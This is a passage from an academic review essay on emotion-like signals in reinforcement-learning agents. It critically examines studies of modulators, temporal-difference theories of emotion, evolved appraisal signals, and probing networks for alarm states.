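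Unlike Sloman's alarms, modulators do not switch on at a particular moment. A MicroPsi agent always has some level of arousal, and the same rules raise it slightly for a missed lunch and more for an oncoming car. A researcher who searched a trained network only for a signal that switches on in emergencies could easily miss such a state.

### Remembered episodes as a source of hunches

Borotschnig (2025), in *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness*, adds memory to needs. The example is an agent moving through a crowd, with one need for company and another for independence. At each step, the agent does the following:

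1. It puts the situation into a category, such as "moderately crowded".
2. It compares its needs with their targets. The gaps produce an emotional state and preferences among broad policies, such as seek, avoid, explore, flee and rest.
3. It finds the most similar past episodes, which carry tags for the emotions before and after and for how well things went. An average of these gives a second emotional state and a second set of preferences.
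4. It combines the two sources and gives each policy a probability.
5. It turns the preferred policies into a movement that suits the situation. Fleeing, for instance, becomes a step away from wherever the threat is.
6. It judges the result, for example by whether its needs are now better satisfied, and stores the episode.

Arousal modulates the fourth step by setting how decisive the agent is. Each policy's probability is proportional to exp(preference / τ), and high arousal lowers τ. Suppose the agent has a preference of 0.6 for fleeing and 0.4 for exploring. It then chooses to flee with a probability of 55% when τ = 1 and 88% when τ = 0.1.

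The part of the agent that chooses receives the averaged emotion and preferences but not the episodes themselves. An agent once knocked over in a crowd might therefore steer away from the next crowd without retrieving any fact about the fall. This resembles Smith and Kirby's account of the man who tenses at barking, in which memory supplies the appraisal directly.

Borotschnig also describes an optional mood, a running average that keeps between 90% and 99% of its value at each step. If nothing else happens, it halves in about 7 steps at 90% and about 69 steps at 99%.

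The design is meant to test whether emotion-like control needs the features that leading theories associate with consciousness. One such feature is a shared workspace whose contents many parts of a system can use in different ways. Arousal does not create one, because it is a single number with a fixed use. Borotschnig concludes that a simple, hand-written version can avoid all of these features, but warns that end-to-end training might bring some of them back in a hidden form.

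This argument concerns what the design contains. The final version appeared with code in *AI & Society* in 2026, but its main text does not test whether such a controller improves an agent's performance. Under Borotschnig's criteria, a controller must store discrete episodes to count as emotion-like, so a recurrent network that encoded the same experience in its hidden state would fail even if it behaved identically. That seems too strict for an account presented as functional, though Borotschnig invites readers to substitute their own criteria.

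### Choosing a fair opponent

According to Lin and colleagues, AI researchers offered a model of emotion commonly ask how it differs from something they already have. A performance test could help answer them, but only if the agent without emotions provides a fair comparison. Adding an emotional mechanism often means giving an agent extra information, such as a danger sensor. It also gives researchers more parameters to tune and lets the agent change its behaviour as conditions change. Any of these can improve a score, and an engineer could supply all of them without mentioning emotion.

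In *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents*, Matthias Scheutz, who helped write Sloman's definition of an emotional state, recommends varying the settings of both designs over a wide range and comparing all the results, so that neither design wins through lucky tuning. He also divides performance by the resources needed to run the design. Suppose one chess program wins 60 games out of 100 using 100 units of computation, and another, guided by something like frustration and pleasure, wins 40 using 10 units. The first wins 0.6 games per unit of computation and the second wins 4.

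Scoring agents by the ratio of performance to resources used is fair to quick, rough mechanisms, which emotions may be. But it can also favour agents that are nearly useless. A program that moved at random would use almost no resources and might score well from a few lucky wins. For a robot that has to cross roads, it would be better to set a minimum level of safety first, then compare resource use among the agents that meet it.

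### Foraging, fear and a tally of fights

From about 2000, Scheutz and colleagues tested simple simulated agents that had to find food on an unbounded plane to survive and reproduce. When two agents competed for the same food item, each had to decide whether to fight or leave. The usual measure was the average number of survivors after many generations.

In one set of experiments, researchers gave agents feedback circuits connected to internal sensors for energy and water, but left how the agents used the output to evolve through mutation. In every run, the agents evolved to move more strongly towards food or water as they ran short of it. Similar experiments produced states like fear, which pushed agents away from other agents and from obstacles, but not states like anger. These results are unusually relevant to trained agents because the circuits acquired their role through selection. The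 researchers still supplied the circuits and sensors, so the experiments do not show that such a circuit would appear in a network without one.

A later study compared agents that had fixed emotional dispositions towards their own kind and towards others, such as "fearful of own, aggressive towards other", with what Scheutz calls adaptive rational agents. The rational agents tallied the conflicts they had won and lost and used the tally to decide who should get the food. More rational agents than emotional ones survived at every plotted setting of the dispositions.

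The tuning in this comparison was fair, since the dispositions covered a whole range of values. The information was not, because only the winners made use of their own history. The result therefore favours adapting over not adapting, and it says little about emotion, particularly as Scheutz's own model of mood works very much like a tally. In that model, each failure raises a number called negative affect by a fixed fraction of the distance left to 1, and each success does the same for positive affect. Both decay over time. The agent then estimates the value of an action as:

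value = (1 + positive² − negative²) × chance of success × benefit − cost

In Scheutz's example, a robot asks people for directions but has no information that the room is too noisy for its speech recognition. If the chance of success times the benefit is 10, the cost of asking is 6, and each failure moves negative affect 30% of the way from its current value to 1, then negative affect rises from 0 to 0.3, 0.51 and 0.66 over three failures, ignoring decay. The value of asking again falls from 4 to 1.4 after two failures and to about −0.3 after three, so the robot stops asking.

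A separate estimate of each action's success rate could do the same job more accurately. Scheutz accepts this and calls the mood a "better-than-nothing stand-in" for when such records are unavailable. The mood's weakness is that it combines the results of different actions, so a robot that has just dropped a cup will be less likely to ask for directions.

Other experiments found that groups foraged better when their members honestly displayed fear and took one another's displays into account. The groups without displays had less information, so any kind of communication might have produced the gain. Scheutz summarises all these experiments without giving effect sizes, and notes that most of them used a single overall cost rather than measuring the cost of running each mechanism.

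### Pleasure decides how much to think

At Leiden University, Broekens and Verbeek (2005), in *Simulation, emotion and information processing*, tested a modulator with a narrower job. Their agent learned its way around a small grid containing food (+1), lava (−1) and, in one task, a roadblock (−0.5). Before each move it could imagine the results of possible next moves, one step ahead. Imagining all of them usually helped it to learn but took the most effort. The agent's "pleasure" set how many it imagined:

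pleasure = (recent average reward − (long-term average − f × σ)) / (2 × f × σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the long-term rewards, and f sets how sensitive pleasure is. The result stays between 0 and 1. If the long-term average is 0.1, σ is 0.2 and f is 1, then a recent average of 0.2 gives a pleasure of 0.75, and a recent average of −0.1 gives 0. The agent imagined only the most promising moves when pleasure was high, and all of them when it was low.

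Each run lasted 255 trials. Halfway through, the researchers moved the agent without warning from a simple search for food to a maze where it had to cross the roadblock to reach the food. The agent's pleasure fell sharply and it began to imagine more, then imagined less again as it mastered the new maze. Each comparison agent kept the same strategy throughout, imagining nothing, only the best move, the best half of the moves, or every move.

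The agent with pleasure learned about as well as these agents, but needed only about 33% as many imagined moves as the agent that imagined everything and about 70% as many as the one that imagined the best half. Broekens and Verbeek averaged its results over 30 ways of setting the pleasure formula instead of picking the best, which makes the reduction more convincing. They also report a few cases in which it outperformed all the fixed agents, but the one they tested statistically was a single combination out of 240, so it is weak evidence.

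Broekens and Verbeek didn't compare their agent with one that adapts without a pleasure signal. Such an agent could imagine more moves whenever its predictions failed, or imagine a random number of moves with the same average. They also knew from earlier work that simple, goal-directed tasks suit a narrow strategy and complex ones a broad strategy, and they built a task that moved from one to the other. Their experiment shows that imagining more moves helps when an agent is doing badly, but not that pleasure is the best signal for when to do so, or that a designer has to supply a signal. A network trained with a small penalty for each imagined move might well learn when imagining is worthwhile.

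### Dopamine and serotonin in a deep agent

A study from 2025 brought the idea to deep reinforcement learning. Fumarola and Ruan, in *Mood Manifolds*, started with an actor–critic agent, a network in which one output chooses actions and another estimates values. They added three numbers from outside the network and named them after brain chemicals:

- A "dopamine" gain multiplies the temporal-difference error, which trains both outputs.
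- One "serotonin" coefficient rewards the agent for keeping its choice of actions varied.
- The other "serotonin" coefficient subtracts a penalty from the reward when the agent is near danger.

The first test was *Pac-Mind*, a maze in which the agent collects pellets and loses 100 points if a ghost catches it. The danger penalty was 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance to the nearest threatening ghost. The researchers trained agents with 36 combinations of the three numbers, each for 50,000 episodes with five random seeds. The baseline, with a gain of 1 and no serotonin terms, averaged 134 points and collided with a ghost in 2.1% of episodes. Raising the gain to 4 increased the score to 155, but high-gain agents had some of the highest collision rates, up to about 4.5%. Adding only the danger penalty reduced the collision rate to 0.7% and the score to 115.

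The second test used rooms containing lava and spikes from the game environment MiniHack:

| Setting | Average score | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 94 | 4.1% |
| High dopamine | 116 | 12.3% |
| High serotonin | 85 | 1.3% |
| Both high | 105 | 4.9% |

Fumarola and Ruan conclude that three numbers are enough to move an agent between impulsive and cautious behaviour. The baseline makes this hard to judge. In *Pac-Mind*, the cautious agents trained with a hand-written measure of their distance from danger, which the baseline did not receive. Penalising an agent for approaching ghosts is an ordinary way of making it avoid them. Engineers also routinely reward this type of agent for varied actions, so a baseline without that reward is weaker than a standard one. Fumarola and Ruan also compared 35 alternatives with a single baseline setting, whose learning rate they did not tune separately.

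Some of the effects are puzzling. In MiniHack, the danger signal was 1 when the agent stood on lava or spikes and 0 everywhere else, so the full danger penalty raised the total penalty for lava only from 100 to 101. That seems too small a change to explain much of the fall in deaths from 4.1% to 1.3%. The dopamine result is also odd. The training method, Adam, scales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying every error by 4 should largely cancel out. Training also capped the size of the gradients, which might explain part of the difference.

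A more basic problem with calling these numbers moods is that they are training settings, not modulators. In Fumarola and Ruan's published algorithm, the three numbers affect only how training changes the weights, and the network that chooses actions never receives them. Changing them in a finished agent should therefore not change its behaviour, although Fumarola and Ruan write that an agent can switch from impulsive to cautious in the middle of a game without any change to its weights. They describe their traces of such a switch as "illustrative". They trained a new network for each combination, so the result is better understood as 36 separately trained agents than as one agent with 36 moods.

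### Could the network learn the adjustment itself?

A stronger test would need a modulator that the network receives as an input or that directly changes how it picks actions. It would also need an environment where the right level of caution varies, such as a maze where ghosts are slow in some episodes and fast in others. The modulated agent should be compared with two others. One is an ordinary agent that receives the same danger signal as an extra input and is tuned with equal effort. The other is a recurrent agent with no danger signal, trained across many such mazes. Its hidden state could record a narrow escape, and its policy could then become more careful for the rest of the episode.

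Fumarola and Ruan mention recurrent agents like this as a heavier alternative to their own method but did not run one. Marinier, Laird and Lewis's maze experiment also had no comparison agent without feelings.

Hand-added modulators could still be useful even if the recurrent agent did equally well. An engineer can read a number labelled "caution" and turn it up before sending a robot into a crowded street, which is much harder to do with a pattern spread across a hidden state. Fumarola and Ruan suggest that people could also treat a sudden rise in the risk coefficient as a warning of a hazard before a collision. In their experiments, though, a person chose the coefficient and it stayed fixed for the whole episode, so it could not have served as a warning. The agent would need its own way to detect danger and raise the coefficient.

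## The view that reward learning already produces appraisal signals

Fumarola and Ruan added three emotion-like numbers to an agent that, at every training step, already estimated future reward and calculated how wrong its last estimate had been. Joost Broekens, who built the grid agent with Verbeek, thinks these calculations are the core of emotion. He argues in *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion* that if emotions emerge from reward learning, any agent that learns this way "automatically possesses" a model of emotion, so nobody needs to design one.

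### Joy as an error in prediction

Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, proposes that all emotions are manifestations of the temporal-difference error. The formula differs from the Q-learning rule only in using the action a′ that the agent actually selects next, which may not be the best one available:

error = r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

A positive error is joy, a negative error is distress, and the size of the error is the intensity of the emotion. When the car turned into the robot's street, the error of −8.2 was the robot's distress.

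Hope and fear are errors that the agent anticipates. To anticipate them, it needs a world model, which lets it imagine a step and calculate the resulting error. Suppose the robot has seen the car and its situation is now worth 2. If it imagines being hit, which gives a reward of −100 and ends the walk, the imagined error is −100 + 0 − 2 = −102, and this is fear. If a robot on an empty street imagined a car turning in, the error would be −8.2, a much milder fear.

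The theory explains why fear can depend more on imagination than on danger. Broekens describes his six-year-old son climbing rocks and then looking into a ravine while his mother held him. The boy was not afraid in either place. The rocks were more dangerous, but his mother was very frightened at the ravine because she could imagine him falling. The theory also fits the order in which emotions develop. Infants show distress in the first months of life, but researchers usually first report fear at seven or eight months, when some ability to anticipate may have appeared.

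Fear requires the agent to imagine possible futures separately. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a car will turn in, and the robot's estimate of 10 already takes this into account. The error is −8.2 if the car comes and about +0.9 if it doesn't. These errors cancel out when weighted by their probabilities, as they must whenever an estimate is accurate. A robot that calculated only the average would therefore anticipate no error and have neither hope nor fear. Marsella and Gratch's requirement that an agent represent possible outcomes separately still applies, although the outcomes no longer have to be symbols in a planner.

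*A reinforcement learning model of joy, distress, hope and fear* (Broekens, Jacobs and Jonker, 2015) presented an earlier, simpler version of the theory. It defined hope as a positive learned value of the current state and fear as a negative one. By that definition, the robot facing the car is mildly hopeful, because the learned value of its state is still 2.

The earlier definition also depends on where the designer sets the zero point for reward. If an agent's task never ends and it receives one extra point at every step, then with γ = 0.9 every value rises by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so a state worth −5 is now worth 5. The agent has no reason to change any of its choices, because every action has gained equally, but its fear now counts as hope. The temporal-difference error stays the same, since the extra point and the higher values cancel out. This alone makes the 2018 definition better, although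 under that definition agents without a world model can't have hope or fear.

### Emotions that fade with learning

An agent's errors shrink as its estimates improve. Broekens takes this as support for the theory, because people's joy also fades when they hear a joke repeatedly. Similarly, Simon's cyclist is interrupted less often as she gets better at riding.

The same feature makes expected losses hard to explain. Like Marinier, Laird and Lewis's intensity formula, the theory predicts no distress when a fully expected death occurs, although it can predict distress earlier, when the expectation changed. Gratch and Marsella's Battleship experiment is also some evidence against the theory, because changes in the probability of winning predicted the players' emotions poorly. Broekens could reply that the players were reporting a mood, which he does not count as an emotion because it isn't a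 reaction to a particular event, but this would make the theory harder to test with questionnaires.

Broekens also excludes surprise, rage and startle from his theory. He excludes surprise because it need not be good or bad. He calls rage and startle "proto-emotions", hard-wired responses that work without any evaluation of whether things have got better or worse. For Sloman, though, being startled is the standard example of a primary emotion, and it is what a fast alarm produces. So even if Broekens is right about emotion, he hasn't shown that reward learning can replace an alarm, because his theory leaves out the clearest product of one.

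### Four of Scherer's checks

An error tells an agent whether things have got better or worse. Appraisal theories need more than this, and Broekens claims that most of their variables have some counterpart in reinforcement learning, except those concerning responsibility and social norms. Zhang, Broekens and Jokinen (2023), in *Modeling Cognitive-Affective Processes with Appraisal and Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for four of the checks in Scherer's theory:

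| Check | How the model calculates it |
|---|---|
| Suddenness | 1 minus the share of past occasions on which the same action in the same state led to this result |
| Goal relevance | The size of the temporal-difference error, ignoring its sign |
| Conduciveness | The same error with its sign, rescaled so that 0 is very bad, 0.5 neutral and 1 very good |
| Power | The average value of the actions now available, minus the lowest |

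In one of their examples, someone with no computer skills is taking an online exam when the internet fails. The simulated agent has usually gone straight from this state to its goal, so the failure has a suddenness of 0.8. The only action left leads to a penalty, which makes relevance 1, conduciveness 0 and power 0. A classifier trained on Scherer's table of emotions and their typical appraisals then labels the pattern as fear. An expert facing a computer error would have more power, because a useful action is available, and would more likely be angry.

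The formulas are simple, but two of the four checks are calculated from the same number. In the happiness example, relevance is 0.67 and conduciveness is 0.83, which is 0.67 halved and added to 0.5. A very important event that is equally good and bad would produce no error, so the model would treat it as irrelevant. It could not represent the conflict facing Gratch and Marsella's Dr. Tom, who weighs relief from pain against an earlier death.

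More oddly, power can rise when an agent gains only a harmful option. Power is the average action value minus the lowest, so an agent with two actions worth 5 each has a power of 0. If the agent is beside a cliff and can also jump off for −100, the average falls to −30 and the lowest value to −100, which raises its power to 70.

To test the model, Zhang and colleagues wrote 11 short stories about people using technology and built a small decision problem for each. An agent learned each problem with a table of values, not a neural network. Human readers rated what the main character would feel:

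| Emotions in the stories | Readers' task | Fit between model and readers (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven varied emotions | Rate every emotion freely | 0.65 |
| The same seven | Choose one emotion for each story | 0.92 |
| Anxiety, despair, irritation, rage | Rate every emotion freely | 0.29 |
| The same four | Choose one emotion for each story | 0.62 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the 0.29 partly to how little the ratings varied, since all four stories were unpleasant. They wrote each story to fit an emotion's appraisal profile and then designed the decision problem to match the story, so the 0.92 tests whether readers' views of emotions match Scherer's table. The study leaves open whether an agent trained on some ordinary task, with no appraisals in mind, would pass through states that fit the table. Zhang and colleagues also left out urgency, as Marinier, Laird and Lewis's program did,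 and say it is hard to represent in this kind of model.

### Evolving a reward function

Zhang and her co-authors began with a psychologist's list and looked for matching quantities. Sequeira, Melo and Paiva, a team in Lisbon, searched for useful quantities first and consulted the psychology afterwards. They first published their experiments in 2014 and summarise them in *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2016).

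Their agents hunted prey in small grid worlds, and an agent's fitness was the number of prey it caught. The agents' limited perception made some of the worlds difficult. In one, the agent had to manage both hunger and thirst. In another, the value of the prey changed with the seasons, and in a third, a fence became harder to cross the more often the agent crossed it. An agent rewarded only for catching prey can do badly in such worlds, and an extra reward, such as one for visiting somewhere new, might help. The researchers looked for the extra rewards that would help most.

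The researchers answered it with *genetic programming*, which improves formulas by a process like natural selection:

1. They generated a random population of reward formulas. The ingredients included the number of times the agent had visited a state, the estimated value of an action, and the perceived distance to a goal.
2. Each formula went to an agent, which learned to behave in whatever way earned the most reward by that formula.
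3. They scored the agent by the prey it caught, regardless of how much reward its own formula had given it.
4. The best formulas survived. The others changed by mutation, which alters part of a formula, or crossover, which combines parts of two.
5. They repeated this until the population settled.

There were therefore two levels of improvement. Each agent learned during its own lifetime, and the reward it learned from evolved over generations. The researchers then analysed the most successful formulas and reduced them to five signals:

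| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Fitness | The external reward that the agent expects from an action right away |
| Value | The long-term reward that it expects from the action |
| Advantage | How good the action is compared with the best one available |
| Predictability | How likely the action is to lead to a particular state |
| Novelty | How new a state is, with a negative sign, so that familiar states score higher |

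For example, if the best available action is worth 10 and the agent takes one worth 7, the advantage is −3. Sequeira and colleagues count only four new general-purpose signals, presumably because the fitness signal estimates the reward that the task already provides.

To find out whether the signals were useful elsewhere, they moved to larger and more complex worlds based on Pac-Man. The agent's reward was now a weighted sum:

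reward = w₁ × fitness + w₂ × value + w₃ × advantage + w₄ × predictability + w₅ × novelty

The researchers sampled many sets of weights to find the ones that worked best. They report that the signals guided the agent better than the external reward alone and helped make up for its limited perception.

That is encouraging, but the comparison favoured the new signals. The external reward alone is one setting of the weights, with w₁ at 1 and the rest at 0, so the best setting found in a search of many should do at least as well. It would have been more informative to reuse the weights that had worked in the foraging worlds, or to run the same search on five signals that evolution had rejected.

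### What emerged, and from what

After the search, Sequeira and colleagues compared their five signals with the main dimensions psychologists use to describe appraisals: novelty, intrinsic pleasantness, motivation, power and coping, and social considerations. They found correspondences between the two. In their view, this supports the hypothesis that appraisal provides essential information that perception alone does not.

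The designers supplied visit counts, values and predicted transitions as building blocks. The search could select and combine these quantities but did not have to invent them, so the appraisals did not arise solely from the agent's goal of catching prey. The researchers point out that most reinforcement-learning algorithms compute these quantities anyway. Similarly, Scheutz gave his evolved foragers a feedback circuit, and selection determined how they used it.

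Appraisal theory did not guide the search. Sequeira, Melo and Paiva matched the surviving formulas to psychology afterwards, and they already knew what they hoped to find. In a separate study (2014), they had built reward features by hand from four appraisal dimensions. The novelty measure easily matches the appraisal theme of the same name, "value" could be matched with pleasantness or motivation, and nearly any useful measure of a situation will resemble one of five broad themes. A blind test would have been fairer. Psychologists could have been given a mix of formulas that survived and formulas that died out, without being told which were which, to see whether they picked the survivors as more like appraisals.

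The agents were also very different from deep networks. They learned explicit values and a model of the grid, and their designers could read off each quantity by name. In a deep agent, end-to-end training would have to form such a quantity in the network's activity, with no variable set aside for it. The experiments give good reason to think that novelty or predictability would be worth representing, but they could not test whether training produces a separate signal for either.

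### Eight patterns in a moon landing

Hernández-Marcos and Ros (2024), in *A generic self-learning emotional framework for machines*, used a neural-network agent and let an algorithm sort the agent's experience instead of writing formulas for particular emotions. They propose that every emotion is a distinct pattern over time in quantities that matter to an individual, such as recent rewards and expected future rewards.

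They trained an agent in the ordinary way to play *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft safely. They then ran it on new landings and recorded the reward and the estimated value at each step, which gave 20,220 overlapping sequences of 20 steps. A second network, an *autoencoder*, learned to compress each sequence from 40 numbers to 5 and reconstruct it. A clustering program then divided the compressed sequences into eight groups.

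Hernández-Marcos and Ros then named the groups using a chart of 30 combinations of reward and value patterns. If rewards are average but expected rewards have just fallen well below average, the chart labels the pattern fear. If expected rewards have fallen only to average, the label is anger, on the grounds that the threat still looks manageable. They labelled the eight groups distress, fear, concern, neutral or slight concern, excitement, satisfaction, and two degrees of optimism. Pleasant emotions made up 44.1% of the sequences and unpleasant ones 26.1%, as one might expect from an agent that flies competently.

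Hernández-Marcos and Ros checked the names by asking 96 people to watch short clips of the landings and rate the pilot's pleasure, arousal and dominance from 1 to 9. There were 48 clips, and the participants didn't know which group each came from. Their ratings agreed closely and put the groups in a sensible order, from distress as the least pleasant to satisfaction as the most. Only the two degrees of optimism were statistically hard to tell apart (p = 0.116). In published lists of emotion words, the ratings for distress were close to those for "helpless" and "scared", and the ratings for satisfaction were close to those for "proud" and "confident". Excitement fit its name less well, with "startled" and "anxious" among its closest matches.

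I think the ratings support only a modest conclusion. People and the clustering program could agree simply because both were tracking how well the landing was going. Anyone watching a spacecraft tip over will rate its pilot as unhappy, and the value estimate falls at the same moment because the agent is about to lose points. Dominance ratings closely followed pleasure ratings, which also suggests that one underlying scale explains much of the variation in both. It would have been useful to sort the clips by estimated value alone, to see how much the 20-step patterns added.

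The number eight shouldn't carry much weight either. Hernández-Marcos and Ros found that seven or eight groups fitted best, depending somewhat on the random starting point, and they describe their final choice as arbitrary. The algorithm learned a way to divide up the pilot's history, and the emotion labels came from the chart.

More importantly for a comparison with EMA or Soar, the emotions had no effect on the landing. The pilot that people rated as frightened would have flown the same way without the autoencoder. Hernández-Marcos and Ros designed a version that feeds the compressed pattern back into the agent as an extra input, but they did not build it for this experiment.

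### Why call it an emotion?

Broekens has asked more directly than most critics of the approach which quantity should measure an appraisal. *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion* uses the appraisal of control as an example. One researcher might measure control by how much the value of the agent's situation changes from one moment to the next, which reflects how completely the agent has learned its task. Another might use the gap between the best and worst values in the next situation, which reflects how much freedom of choice the agent has. Broekens considers both measures equally plausible, and he later published a third, a formula for power, with Zhang and Jokinen.

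These measures can disagree about the same situation. On a straight, empty road, an experienced walker's prospects hardly change from step to step, so by the first measure she has mastered the situation. But if walking a little faster or slower makes no difference, her control is close to zero by the second measure. A researcher who can choose between such formulas after seeing the results will usually find one that fits them.

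Even joy may not be identical to the temporal-difference error, although both fade with repetition, depend on expectations and are linked to dopamine. Broekens asks whether these similarities mean that they are the same thing, and proposes using shared benchmarks to decide such questions. For instance, an agent that had learned to fear a place should gradually lose its fear if nothing bad happened there again. Such tests could rule out signals that don't behave like the emotion, but passing them would be weaker evidence, because nearly any measure of surprise will fade as the surprise wears off.

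Descriptions of behaviour face the same difficulty. In *Artificial Emotion*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe robots that move more cautiously and save energy as their batteries run down, although nobody programmed them to be anxious. Li and colleagues interpret this as emotion-like behaviour that emerges from what is at stake for the robot. That may be right, but a policy that receives the battery level as an input can learn to move less when the level is low, just as it can learn to respond to any other input.

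Researchers taking this approach have since become more cautious about calling such signals affect. In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) average the size of the last few temporal-difference errors, regardless of sign, and call the result "Insight". The signal is meant to show a human teacher that a robot is learning even when it seems to be failing. They state that they are not equating the error with affect, and they have not yet tested whether teachers understand the signal.

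Hilpert and colleagues simulated a cleaning robot on an 8 × 8 grid. It earned 0.5 for each patch of dirt and 1 for reaching the exit, and lost 1 for breaking a vase. Insight peaked in the first 2,400 steps, before the robot's rewards had visibly improved, and then faded as the robot mastered the task. But the signal stayed high at the vases. The researchers compare this to trauma, though they warn against taking the word literally, and suggest that the robot "remembers" these accidents as worse than its successes.

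With the robot's learning rate of 0.1, each repetition of the same mistake removes a tenth of the remaining error, so an initial error of −1 would still be about −0.35 after ten repetitions. The robot starts avoiding vases long before it has broken that many in the same way, so its estimates there stay unfinished and each rare accident still produces an error. A robot that had fully learned the penalty for breaking a vase would show no error on hitting one. The signal therefore marks places where learning stopped early, which is useful to a teacher but quite different from a lasting memory of harm.

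### What is left when training stops

Most of these signals are part of the learning process, and an agent may stop learning once people start using it. Broekens notes that learning values and using them to select actions are separate processes. How much this matters depends on the kind of agent.

In an actor–critic agent such as the lunar pilot, the critic estimates values to help train the actor, and the actor alone chooses what to do. If the two are separate networks, an engineer can delete the critic after training without changing how the spacecraft flies. Deleting it would also remove half the input to Hernández-Marcos and Ros's eight emotions, so those patterns are not controlling the pilot.

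A Q-learning agent needs its values because it chooses actions by comparing them. They resemble EMA's desirability in that changing one can change what the agent does. Once the updates stop, however, the agent no longer needs to calculate the temporal-difference error. On Broekens's theory, its joy and distress would therefore end with training, even though it would still avoid cars just as well.

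An agent that plans with a world model comes closest to the frightened mother at the ravine, because it imagines a bad outcome and can immediately act differently. But it can do this by comparing the values of the futures it imagines and choosing the best. Subtracting the value it currently expects from each would turn these values into prediction errors without changing their order. An observer could easily calculate the fear, but it might play no part in the agent's choice.

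Broekens accepts something close to this. In the 2018 theory, fear is the manifestation of an adjustment that drives behaviour, but does not drive behaviour itself. In the earlier discussion, he writes that an emotion that is "purely an epiphenomenon", a by-product with no effects of its own, could still help people understand a robot. He also points out that when designers use fear only to shape an agent's rewards, the agent may do better on average over its lifetime, but it lacks the immediate response of biological fear, which makes an animal flee or freeze at once.

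That is a fair defence of the signals as a display, but without influence on the agent's behaviour they lack what matters most for matching a hand-built alarm. The error could regain that influence in an agent that keeps learning while it works, or in a recurrent agent that receives its rewards as inputs and learns to carry something like the error forward in its hidden state. None of these experiments looked for such a state, and their agents had no recurrent memory. The researchers calculated the signals from quantities they already knew how to find.

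## What a learned state must do to count as an alarm or an appraisal

A researcher has to decide what would count as an alarm or an appraisal before looking for one inside a trained network. The hand-built systems provide a standard if we describe them by what they do. Their designers disagree about which functions matter, so a trained agent could meet one designer's standard and fail another's.

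### A forager with a predator

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated environment, *ForageWorld*, that makes a good test case. An agent roams an arena of 96 × 96 squares but sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it. It must eat, drink and sleep. Food runs out locally, so the agent must leave patches and return later. Predators appear near the food and chase any agent they can see. The agent earns the most reward when its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and the reward formula has no term for predators.

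Two hypothetical foragers live in this arena. An engineer programmed the first to walk to a remembered food patch along a stored route. At every step, a separate alarm routine estimates how soon a visible predator could arrive. If the estimate is under five steps, the alarm suspends the route, sends the agent to cover, and blocks eating and sleeping for the next 20 steps. The agent then resumes the route.

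The second forager is a recurrent network with 512 hidden units, trained only on the reward. It also runs for cover and later returns to the patch. Its weights stay fixed during the tests, so any information it keeps about a chase must be in its hidden state.

### What each view requires

| Requirement | Who insists on it | The network passes if | The network fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects urgency | Simon, Sloman | An internal state rises as a predator's arrival gets closer | The state is just as high for a predator walking away |
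| Changes a process that began independently | Sloman | The network had a destination before the predator appeared, and an identical copy that meets no predator goes there | It had no destination for the predator to disturb |
| Reaches several subsystems | Sloman for global alarms, Bach | Switching the state on with no predator present changes movement, eating and sleeping | Only the next movement changes |
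| Lasts or lies dormant | Bach, and Sloman for grief and jealousy | The state still affects behaviour after the predator has gone | The agent acts as if it had never met the predator |
| Carries content about likelihood, cause and control | Marsella and Gratch | Changing one of these alone changes the response | A single estimate of how bad things are explains every response |
| Feeds back through coping | Marsella and Gratch | What the response achieves changes the appraisal | The state runs a fixed course whatever the agent does |
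| Monitors the agent's own processing | Sloman, for tertiary emotions | A further state registers that the alarm is on, and can calm it | The agent monitors only its surroundings and its body |

Marinier, Laird and Lewis also require some of the content, mainly relevance and expectation. Broekens's theory requires the least, only a real or imagined change in expected reward, even if that change affects nothing else.

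The written forager passes the first three of the seven tests, and its alarm lasts for 20 steps, but it would fail others because it has no information about who caused the danger, no way of coping and no way of noticing that its alarm keeps going off. It would be unfair to require a trained network to pass all seven before agreeing that it has an alarm, and the first three are enough. An appraisal needs the content, and the agent has to use it.

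A dormant state is easy to miss. Suppose a predator chases one copy of the network away from the northern patch, while an identical copy is not chased. If both are starving, both may go north, because hunger outweighs any caution. The researcher should then feed them and test them again. If only the chased copy now avoids the north, the chase left a state that hunger had masked.

Testing for content requires situations that are equally bad for different reasons. Say one predator has a 20% chance of attacking, but there is no cover, so an attack would certainly succeed. Another has an 80% chance of attacking, but the agent can reach cover three times out of four. The chance of being caught is the same:

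0.2 × 1 = 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2

A network that tracked only this chance would be in the same state in both cases. An agent that appraised likelihood and control separately could keep still to avoid provoking the first predator and run from the second. Testing whether an agent also appraises cause requires a separate comparison, such as one between a predator that the agent woke by walking too close and one that wandered in.

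To test for coping, the researcher could block the entrance to the cover for some agents. An agent that gets inside has gained control over the danger, so its alarm should subside sooner than that of an agent stuck outside. EMA can also cope by lowering its estimate of a danger it cannot escape. To distinguish this from forgetting, the researcher would have to check whether the estimate falls faster in helpless agents than in equally threatened agents with an escape route.

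### Information that nothing uses

Many of these tests begin with a *probe*, a simple classifier that tries to read something from a network's internal activity. The researcher records the forager's hidden state h at many steps and labels each step by whether a predator could arrive within five more. A linear probe then learns weights w and a constant b for the formula:

probability of danger = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

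Here w·h is a weighted sum of the 512 hidden values. If the probe predicts well in new arenas, the hidden state contains information about danger.

The network may still not use that information. Suppose hidden units 1 and 2 both go from 0 to 1 when a predator comes close, and the network calculates its tendency to flee as 3 × unit 1 + 0 × unit 2. A probe can read the danger perfectly from unit 2, but setting unit 2 to zero would not change what the agent does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, notes that such information can be left over from earlier processing. Even a simple probe can pick up unused information. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) cites the view that linear probes reveal features a network uses, while complex ones may pick up features it doesn't, but a probe that only reads unit 2 is linear.

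This happens in real networks too. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines networks that count objects in images. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the activity that represented the objects, but replacing that activity with activity from another image did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count.

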